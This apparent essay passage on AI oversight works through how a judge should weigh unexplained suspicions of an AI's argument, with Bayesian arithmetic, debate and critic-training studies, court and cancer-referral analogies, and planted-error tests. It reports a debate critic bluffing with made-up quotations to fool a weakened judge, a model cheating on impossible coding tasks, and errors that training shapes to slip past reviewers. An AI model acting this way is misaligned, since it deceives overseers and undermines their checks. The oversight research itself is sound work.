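A bare rejection also gives a model little to learn from. If a 20-step argument has one wrong step, the rejection signals an error but leaves all 20 steps to check. In the earlier tests of PaLM 2 on tracking swapped objects, the model corrected more than twice as many wrong answers when told which step to redo.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a training method in which a weaker model criticises a stronger model's answers. The stronger model revises each answer, and the method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. The second condition matters because a model may correct its answer after a vague or irrelevant critique, perhaps just because it had another try. Training on such critiques would teach the model very little about its mistakes.

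*Critique-RL* (2025) gives examples in which a critic identifies a specific error and suggests a change, and the model it critiqued then reaches the right answer. Of 600 critiques that had led to a correct revision, 93.3% were rated high quality. But the sample left out critiques that failed, so this figure doesn't measure how much better specific critiques work than vague ones.

More detailed feedback doesn't always help, either. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) used critiques of individual steps as rewards and found no robust gains from the version it tested. DeepMind's Alice improved although her reward depended only on the judge's votes and any formatting penalties, not on the judge's reasons. Over many attempts, a model can learn from verdicts without reasons, as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

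Training can destroy that difference. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), a verifier trained on an unbalanced mix of right and wrong solutions soon began to call almost everything false. Training on equal numbers of each solved the problem. A model trained on the first verifier's verdicts would have had almost no way to learn which of its solutions were correct.

### False objections that name a step

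Requiring Bob to name the mistake wouldn't be enough to stop him, because a specific objection can also be false. The DeepMind team saw this when it weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then relied mostly on bluffs, such as made-up quotations and false claims that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Verifiers trained only on their scores can likewise learn to invent flaws.

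The protection comes from someone checking the objection. In a debate with the normal judge, Alice found two values of x, 64 and 1/4, that put three expressions in a geometric sequence. Bob wrongly claimed that she had contradicted herself about the case where the first term is zero. His objection was specific enough for the judge to check, so the judge went through that case, confirmed that it gave no solution, checked both of Alice's answers and accepted them.

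Alice can help with the checking if she can reply. Replies made the weakened judge more reliable and raised Alice's accuracy nearly to the level she reached with the normal judge and no replies. They gave no benefit with the normal judge. They also did not make the debate more honest, since Alice began to write in capitals and accuse Bob of misconduct.

Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that a critic helped only when the judge treated its objections as claims to verify and the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. This fits the behaviour of DeepMind's weakened judge, which believed Bob's claims without checking them properly.

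Even a confirmed error may not settle the verdict. DeepMind's judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, and a flawed solution can still reach the right answer. After confirming Bob's objection, the judge might still have to solve the whole problem. Judging whether the argument was sound would have been easier, because one confirmed error in a necessary step would show that it was unsound.

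*RLAC* (2025) describes a method that rewards a critic only for finding errors. When a model writes a biography, the critic names one fact that it thinks is wrong, and a separate program checks that fact against Wikipedia. The critic gets 1 if the fact is wrong, the writer gets 1 if it is right, and the other gets 0. Persuasion doesn't affect the score, so the critic gains nothing from bold type, capitals or a general remark that the biography seems unreliable.

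This training raised the share of correct facts in an eight-billion-parameter model's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed almost six times as many checks. The approach also worked for computer programs, where the critic proposes a test and software runs it. But it needs a reliable way to check the critic's claim. There may be no program that can check a claim about an AI agent's choice of statistical method in a social science project, and a human judge would again have to decide whether the critic is right.

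## How much weight a suspicion deserves, and what it should trigger

Someone still has to decide what to do with a doubtful argument when the judge has no objection to offer or nobody can check the objection. The right decision depends on how common flaws are, how well the judge senses them, and how much harm it does to accept a flawed argument or reject a sound one.

### From a suspicion to a probability

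Suppose 10% of the arguments a judge reads are flawed, and the judge suspects 60% of the flawed arguments and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 arguments, the judge suspects 60 of the 100 flawed ones and 180 of the 900 sound ones. Of those 240 suspicions, 60 are right, so a suspected argument has a 25% chance of being flawed.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the counting:

odds of a flaw after the suspicion = odds before it × likelihood ratio

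The odds before the suspicion are 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 20%, or 3, so the odds afterwards are 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%.

A lack of suspicion is evidence too. The judge has no suspicion of 40% of flawed arguments and 80% of sound ones, so a lack of suspicion halves the odds of a flaw. They fall to 1 to 18, or about a 5% chance.

Whether 25% is high enough to reject the argument depends on the costs. Let p be the probability of a flaw. Accepting the argument has an expected cost of p × C(accept flawed), and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(reject sound). Rejecting is therefore cheaper when:

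p > C(reject sound) / [C(reject sound) + C(accept flawed)]

If accepting a flawed argument is as bad as rejecting a sound one, the threshold for rejection is a 50% chance of a flaw, and the judge should accept the argument despite the suspicion. If accepting a flawed argument is five times as bad, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%, and the judge should reject it.

With these rates, the suspicion affects the decision only when accepting a flawed argument is between 3 and 18 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. Below 3, the judge should accept even suspected arguments. Above 18, the judge should reject even unsuspected ones, because their 5% chance of being flawed is already too high.

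### Strong and weak suspicions

The radiologists who saw mammograms for half a second had a d′ of 1.16. In the usual model, impressions of sound cases follow a normal curve, and impressions of flawed cases follow the same curve shifted upwards by d′ standard deviations. With a neutral criterion, halfway between the two averages, about 72% of flawed cases and 28% of sound ones raise suspicion. A suspicion is therefore about 2.6 times as likely when a case is flawed as when it is sound, and would raise a 10% chance of a flaw to 22%.

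A stricter judge with the same d′ might raise false alarms on only 5% of sound arguments. This judge would catch 31% of the flawed ones, but each suspicion would have a likelihood ratio of 6.3, enough to raise the probability of a flaw from 10% to 41%.

Asking how strong the suspicion is avoids having to choose one criterion. If an impression is x standard deviations above the average for sound arguments, its likelihood ratio is e^(d′(x − d′/2)). With a d′ of 1.16, the ratio is 1.6 when x is 1 and 5.2 when x is 2. A judge with a neutral criterion would report both impressions as "suspicious", although the second is much stronger evidence of a flaw.

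Developers can't observe the strength of a judge's suspicion directly, but they can ask the judge to rate it from 1 to 10 and count how often flawed and sound arguments receive each rating. They shouldn't treat the judge's own percentages as probabilities. In *The Danish cancer pathway for patients with serious non-specific symptoms and signs*, family doctors estimated the risk of cancer in patients they were referring for tests. Patients with higher estimates had cancer more often, but the estimates were almost twice the actual risk.

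### What changes the weight

A suspicion is less likely to be right when flaws are rare. If an overseer is three times as likely to suspect a flawed argument as a sound one, a suspicion raises a 1% chance of a flaw to only about 3%, and a 30% chance to about 56%. The starting estimate should come from similar work, because a model's error rate can vary greatly between tasks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. An overseer who relied on that model's error rate on easy tasks would start with far too low an estimate for hard ones.

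Several judges can provide much stronger evidence than one, but only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a second judge has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as the first. If their errors are independent, two suspicions have a combined ratio of 3 × 3 = 9 and raise the chance of a flaw from 10% to 50%. If the second judge always reacts as the first does, the chance stays at the 25% that one suspicion gives. Even partial overlap removes most of the benefit. If the judges react identically to half of all arguments and independently to the rest, both suspect 48% of the flawed arguments and 12% of the sound ones. The combined ratio is then only 4, and the chance of a flaw is 31%.

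AI judges may make many of the same mistakes. Laddha and colleagues took majority votes from panels of three, drawn from their five best small models, and the panels were only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than a single judge. Those judges had the correct answer in front of them, so the result may not apply to judges who have to find errors unaided. Still, it is a reason to measure how often judges are wrong together before multiplying their ratios. Multiplying measured ratios also weights each judge by past accuracy, unlike the voting experiment that weighted judges by stated confidence.

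A search that finds nothing should reduce the suspicion more if it was more likely to find a flaw. If the search had a probability s of finding any flaw that existed, and never reports a flaw that isn't there, then finding nothing multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − s. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 25% chance that a 20-step argument has a flaw, which would be in only one step. The judge checks ten steps at random and would recognise the faulty one. Then s is 50%, and finding nothing lowers the chance of a flaw to 14%. That is below the 17% threshold, so the judge should accept the argument. If the argument had 200 steps and the same initial 25% chance of a flaw, ten checks would have only a 5% chance of finding it. Finding nothing would lower the chance of a flaw only to 24%, and the judge should still reject the argument.

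This calculation assumes that the flaws that arouse suspicion are as hard to find as other flaws. It also requires a reliable value for s. Zhang and colleagues show how to get one when a conference organiser checks an AI-written schedule against fixed lists of speaker and room requirements. If there are J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, checking one at random has at least a 1/J chance of exposing the problem, whatever the AI says. With 50 requirements, the organiser would need to check 25 different ones to guarantee at least a 50% chance. This guarantee no longer holds if the organiser lets the AI suggest which requirements to check.

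Training an AI against a particular judge can change both the judge's hit rate and its false-alarm rate. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers optimise research by AI agents for human approval, the remaining errors will be mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose training makes every argument look better, so that the hit rate falls from 60% to 15% and the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5%. The judge is still three times as likely to suspect a flawed argument as a sound one, but a lack of suspicion is now almost no evidence that an argument is sound. An unsuspected argument has a 9% chance of being flawed, compared with 5% before training. If training instead makes only flawed arguments look better, and the hit rate falls to 20% while the false-alarm rate stays at 20%, a suspicion is no evidence of a flaw either, because the judge is equally likely to suspect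 flawed and sound arguments.

### Six responses to the same suspicions

The table compares possible rules using the 240 suspicions from the first example. The penalty is 1 for rejecting a sound argument and either 1 or 5 for accepting a flawed one, not counting any extra reviewing.

| Response to a suspicion | Flawed accepted | Sound rejected | Total cost if equally bad | Total cost if accepting a flaw is five times as bad |
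|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No effect | 100 | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| Veto | 40 | 180 | 220 | 380 |
| Half the reward | 70 | 90 | 160 | 440 |
| Up to 100 unexplained rejections | 64 | 64 | 128 | 384 |
| Second, independent judge | 64 | 36 | 100 | 356 |
| Finer breakdown | 52 | 9 | 61 | 269 |

Ignoring an overseer's suspicions is better than letting them veto an argument when accepting a flawed argument is as bad as rejecting a sound one. The two policies do equally well when accepting a flawed argument is three times as bad, and the veto is better when it is five times as bad.

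**Reduced reward.** In training, developers can reduce the reward for a suspected argument rather than withhold it. The table counts losing half the reward as half a rejection, so the result is exactly halfway between no effect and a veto, and can never be better than both. If an accepted argument earns 1 and a suspected one earns 0.5, flawed arguments earn 0.7 on average and sound ones 0.9. The model gains 0.2 from being right, compared with 0.4 under a veto. Halving the penalty also halves the gain from hiding a flaw, so it doesn't make honesty more attractive relative to concealment.

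A partial penalty is more useful when there are several options to choose from. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a system in which several overseers compare each action an AI agent proposes with a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. The penalty grows with the difference between the overseers' scores for the two. Suppose an action is worth 10 and has a concern score of 4, while the cautious alternative is worth 7 and has none. If the penalty is 0.5 per point of concern, the action scores 8 and the agent takes it. If the penalty is 1 per point, the action scores 6 and the agent chooses the cautious alternative.

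The system then adjusts the penalty based on the results. If developers will tolerate bad outcomes 5% of the time, one bad outcome raises the penalty by as much as 19 good ones lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of bad outcomes will not exceed the rate developers tolerate, if a large enough penalty makes the agent safe. But the system has to observe the bad outcomes. If nobody discovers that an argument was flawed, the system will count accepting it as a success and lower the penalty.

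Developers could let the judge reject a fixed number of arguments without giving a reason. If the judge uses 100 of these rejections on its strongest suspicions, the normal-curve model predicts that about 36 will fall on flawed arguments and 64 on sound ones. If accepting a flawed argument is five times as bad as rejecting a sound one, this works almost as well as a veto and rejects only about a third as many sound arguments.

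The budget also limits the damage from a manipulative critic. A critic that made the judge suspect everything could get all 900 sound arguments rejected under a veto, but no more than 100 under this rule. However, the judge has to compare the arguments before rejecting any. If they arrive one at a time, the judge may run out of rejections too early, and an arguer who knows this could wait until then to present a weak argument.

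In the table, a second judge is assumed to have the same rates as the first and to make independent errors. The second judge reads only the arguments the first one suspects, and an argument is rejected only if both are suspicious. If accepting a flawed argument is five times as bad as rejecting a sound one, this rule does less harm than a veto, by the equivalent of 24 wrongly rejected sound arguments. But it takes 240 extra reviews, so it is worthwhile only if the burden of a review is less than a tenth of the harm of wrongly rejecting a sound argument. If the judges react identically to half of all arguments, the reduction in harm falls from 24 to 12.

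**A finer breakdown.** The judge can ask the arguer to divide a suspected argument into smaller steps for someone to check. If this exposes 80% of the flaws and leads to the mistaken rejection of 5% of the sound arguments, as assumed in the table, each breakdown reduces the average loss, compared with a veto, by 0.46 times the loss from wrongly rejecting a sound argument. That is more than four times the reduction from a second judge.

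The result depends heavily on the assumption that the breakdown exposes 80% of flaws. If it exposed only 10%, accepting every argument that passed would have a total loss of 479, much worse than a veto. The judge should accept an argument that passes only if the breakdown has more than about a 43% chance of exposing a flaw. If the argument is too long for the breakdown to reach that level, the arguer can look for a more stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on every step being right.

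A suspicion can be useful even when it is too weak to justify rejection. On these figures, asking for a breakdown of an unsuspected argument would save only 0.16, about a third as much as for a suspected one. If there is time to check only some of the arguments, the judge's suspicions are a good way to choose them.

### How courts treat an unexplained doubt

American courts have treated unexplained doubts differently depending on what the doubts would lead to. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), police officer McFadden watched two men take turns walking past a shop and looking in its window, about 24 times in all. They conferred after each trip, once with a third man. McFadden suspected they were planning a robbery, patted down their clothes and found guns.

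The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search, ruling that an officer can pat someone down for weapons without enough evidence for an arrest, because a pat-down is less intrusive. But the officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts", and courts should give no weight to an "inchoate and unparticularized suspicion". The Court was discussing the search for weapons and left open when police could detain someone for questioning, but later decisions applied the same standard to stops.

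The Court acknowledged that each thing McFadden saw the men do might have been innocent in itself, but thought that together their actions justified investigating. A judge of an AI's argument could similarly describe a suspicious pattern, such as a series of convenient choices about which data to leave out, without claiming that any one choice was wrong. That objection would meet the Court's standard even if it didn't satisfy a rule requiring the judge to identify a faulty step.

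The Court rejected hunches mainly because it wanted judges to be able to review an officer's decision afterwards by an objective standard. Even an officer with an excellent record of correct hunches would have to give facts. If an officer's good faith were enough, people's protection from searches would depend on police discretion.

A juror's doubt has the opposite effect, since it prevents the state from punishing someone. Some judges tell jurors that a reasonable doubt is one "based on reason". Newman, a federal appeals judge, objects in *Taking “Beyond a Reasonable Doubt” Seriously* (2019) that a juror should be free to acquit because of a gut feeling. He also worries that jurors may expect the defendant to supply the reason. But he acknowledges that the Supreme Court has said a reasonable doubt is, at a minimum, one based on reason.

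Courts have disagreed about whether jurors must be able to state that reason. In a 1994 ruling published by Leagle, a New York appeals court upheld an instruction that jurors should be able to give their fellow jurors a reason for their doubt if asked. The court held that the instruction described how clear the doubt should be and did not require jurors to explain it. In *People v. Jackson*, an earlier New York case, the defence lawyer objected that such an instruction would penalise less articulate jurors, who might vote guilty because they couldn't explain their doubts. The state's highest court did not rule on that objection because the defendant made a different argument on appeal.

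In 2015, Washington State's supreme court ruled that a judge was wrong to define a reasonable doubt as one "for which a reason can be given", when the correct wording was one "for which a reason exists" (Court of Appeals of Washington, 2015). The same distinction applies to a flawed argument, which may contain a definite error that the overseer has sensed but can't name. However, jurors and overseers can't always tell whether a reason exists until someone finds it.

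These cases suggest asking what rejecting an AI's argument would do. If the argument is for releasing a new program, rejecting it leaves things as they are, much as an acquittal does, and it is reasonable to let an unexplained doubt count. If the argument supports a person's claim for disability benefits, rejecting it could deprive that person of money. The person would have a good case for demanding a reason that someone else can review, even if the judge's hunches are usually right.

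The criminal standard also implies a threshold. Newman cites the traditional view that it is better to free ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, jurors should convict only when they are at least 91% sure. Newman would tell them to be at least 95% certain, which implies a ratio of 19 to 1, although he avoids calling this certainty a probability. In the first example, an argument that aroused no suspicion had a 94.7% chance of being sound, which meets the ten-to-one standard but falls just short of Newman's.

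### A gut feeling as grounds for tests

Family doctors in England can refer a patient for cancer tests because of a "gut feeling" that the patient has cancer. This is one of the criteria for referral to pathways for people with vague symptoms, such as weight loss or tiredness, that don't point to one kind of cancer. NHS England's *Faster Diagnosis Framework* (2022) set out plans for these pathways. Before they existed, such patients often saw their family doctor several times before a referral, and more often had late-stage cancer at diagnosis.

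The doctor has to describe the reasons for the feeling but doesn't have to say where the cancer might be. The framework also recommends blood tests, a chest X-ray and other basic checks before the referral. A specialist who thinks the referral is inappropriate should discuss it with the family doctor, and only the family doctor can downgrade or withdraw it. An oversight system could similarly require a second reviewer who disagreed with a suspicion to consult the judge who raised it before dismissing it.

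Gut feelings can play this role because the response is a test, not a treatment. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, generally recommends urgent referral or tests when symptoms carry at least a 3% risk of cancer. It chose that figure after considering the financial cost and clinical downsides of testing more people. By the threshold formula, a 3% threshold implies that failing to investigate a cancer is about 32 times as bad as testing someone who doesn't have one. A doctor would need far stronger evidence before starting chemotherapy.

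Most referrals are false alarms, even in successful programmes. *First results from five multidisciplinary diagnostic centre (MDC) projects* reports that 241 (8%) of 2,961 patients referred to English pilot centres had cancer. In the Danish study, the figure was 16% for all referred patients and 24% for those whose doctor had recorded a gut feeling. That gives the gut feeling a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, far below the 25.5 for Flemish doctors who felt that something was wrong with a child. But the Danish doctors had already decided to refer all these patients, so this ratio measures only what the gut feeling added within that group.

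Ordinary medical tests can be fairly weak evidence too. At a Swedish clinic for similar patients, an abnormal chest X-ray had a likelihood ratio of 3.5 and an abnormal calcium level 2.7, according to *Diagnostic center for primary care patients with nonspecific symptoms and suspected cancer*. A suspicion with a ratio of 3 would be about as informative as some routine test results. About 22% of the clinic's patients had cancer, and an abnormal X-ray would raise a patient's probability of cancer to about 50%, which calls for more tests but doesn't settle the diagnosis.

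Family doctors seem to use gut feelings in much the same way. Those interviewed for *GPs’ use of gut feelings when assessing cancer risk* said they didn't rely on a gut feeling alone. It prompted them to look for more evidence, partly to help them decide and partly to avoid seeming unscientific.

### Measuring a judge with planted errors

To use any of these calculations for a particular judge, developers need to know that judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate. One way to measure them is to plant errors in arguments that experts have already checked:

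1. Collect sound arguments of the kind the judge will review, and put one flaw into half of them. Include omissions and selective evidence as well as false steps.
2. Mix them with the judge's ordinary work, without telling the judge which are tests. Never show the same judge both a flawed argument and its original.
3. Ask for a suspicion rating before the judge searches for an error or hears anyone else's opinion.
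4. For each rating, divide the share of flawed arguments that received it by the share of sound ones that did. The result is that rating's likelihood ratio.

Hiding the tests among ordinary work matters because a judge who expects half the arguments to be flawed may become more suspicious of all of them. The experts' checking also matters because errors they miss can inflate the measured false-alarm rate. If 10% of the supposedly sound arguments contain such errors, and the judge suspects 60% of those, the measured rate rises from 20% to 24% and the ratio falls from 3 to 2.5.

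A small test gives a very uncertain ratio. If the judge suspects 15 of 25 flawed arguments and 5 of 25 sound ones, the estimated ratio is 3, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 7.0. With a 10% base rate, the chance that a suspected argument is flawed could then be anywhere from 13% to 44%, so developers can't tell whether that chance exceeds the 17% threshold. With 100 arguments of each kind and the same rates of suspicion, the interval narrows to between 2.0 and 4.6. The chance of a flaw is then between 18% and 34%, and even the lower figure is just above the threshold.

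### When the measured rates stop applying

Even a precise ratio applies only to flaws like the ones in the test. Laddha and colleagues' best judges were right 92% to 97% of the time on mathematics but only 76% to 80% on the common-sense test HellaSwag. For some families of models, the gap between mathematics and general questions was nearly 40 points. Developers who measured those judges only on mathematics would trust them far too much on other kinds of questions.

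People who plant errors will also tend to plant the kinds of errors that humans make. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI agents may make "alien mistakes" that reviewers don't think to look for. Their example is an agent that writes a test for whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer who had practised on sign errors and missing cases might feel no unease about a file name.

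Zhang and colleagues also point out that when a method sets its error rate from labelled examples, its guarantee depends on how well those examples represent real use. The organiser's random check of a schedule doesn't have this weakness, because its chance of finding a conflict follows from the number of requirements, but we can't work out the reliability of a judge's hunch that way.

Developers can test for the problem by keeping some kinds of error out of the judge's practice and measuring the hit rate on those separately. They can also use real errors discovered after a judge had rated the argument, and repeat the measurements whenever they retrain the arguer.

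Until they have those results, they can reduce the likelihood ratio to allow for unfamiliar flaws. Suppose the judge can't sense half of the flaws in real use, and suspects those only as often as it suspects sound arguments. The hit rate is then the average of 60% and 20%, which is 40%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 2. A suspicion now raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 18%, barely above the threshold for rejection when accepting a flawed argument is five times as bad as rejecting a sound one. If somewhat more than half of the flaws are unfamiliar, suspicion alone no longer justifies rejection, though it may still justify a check.
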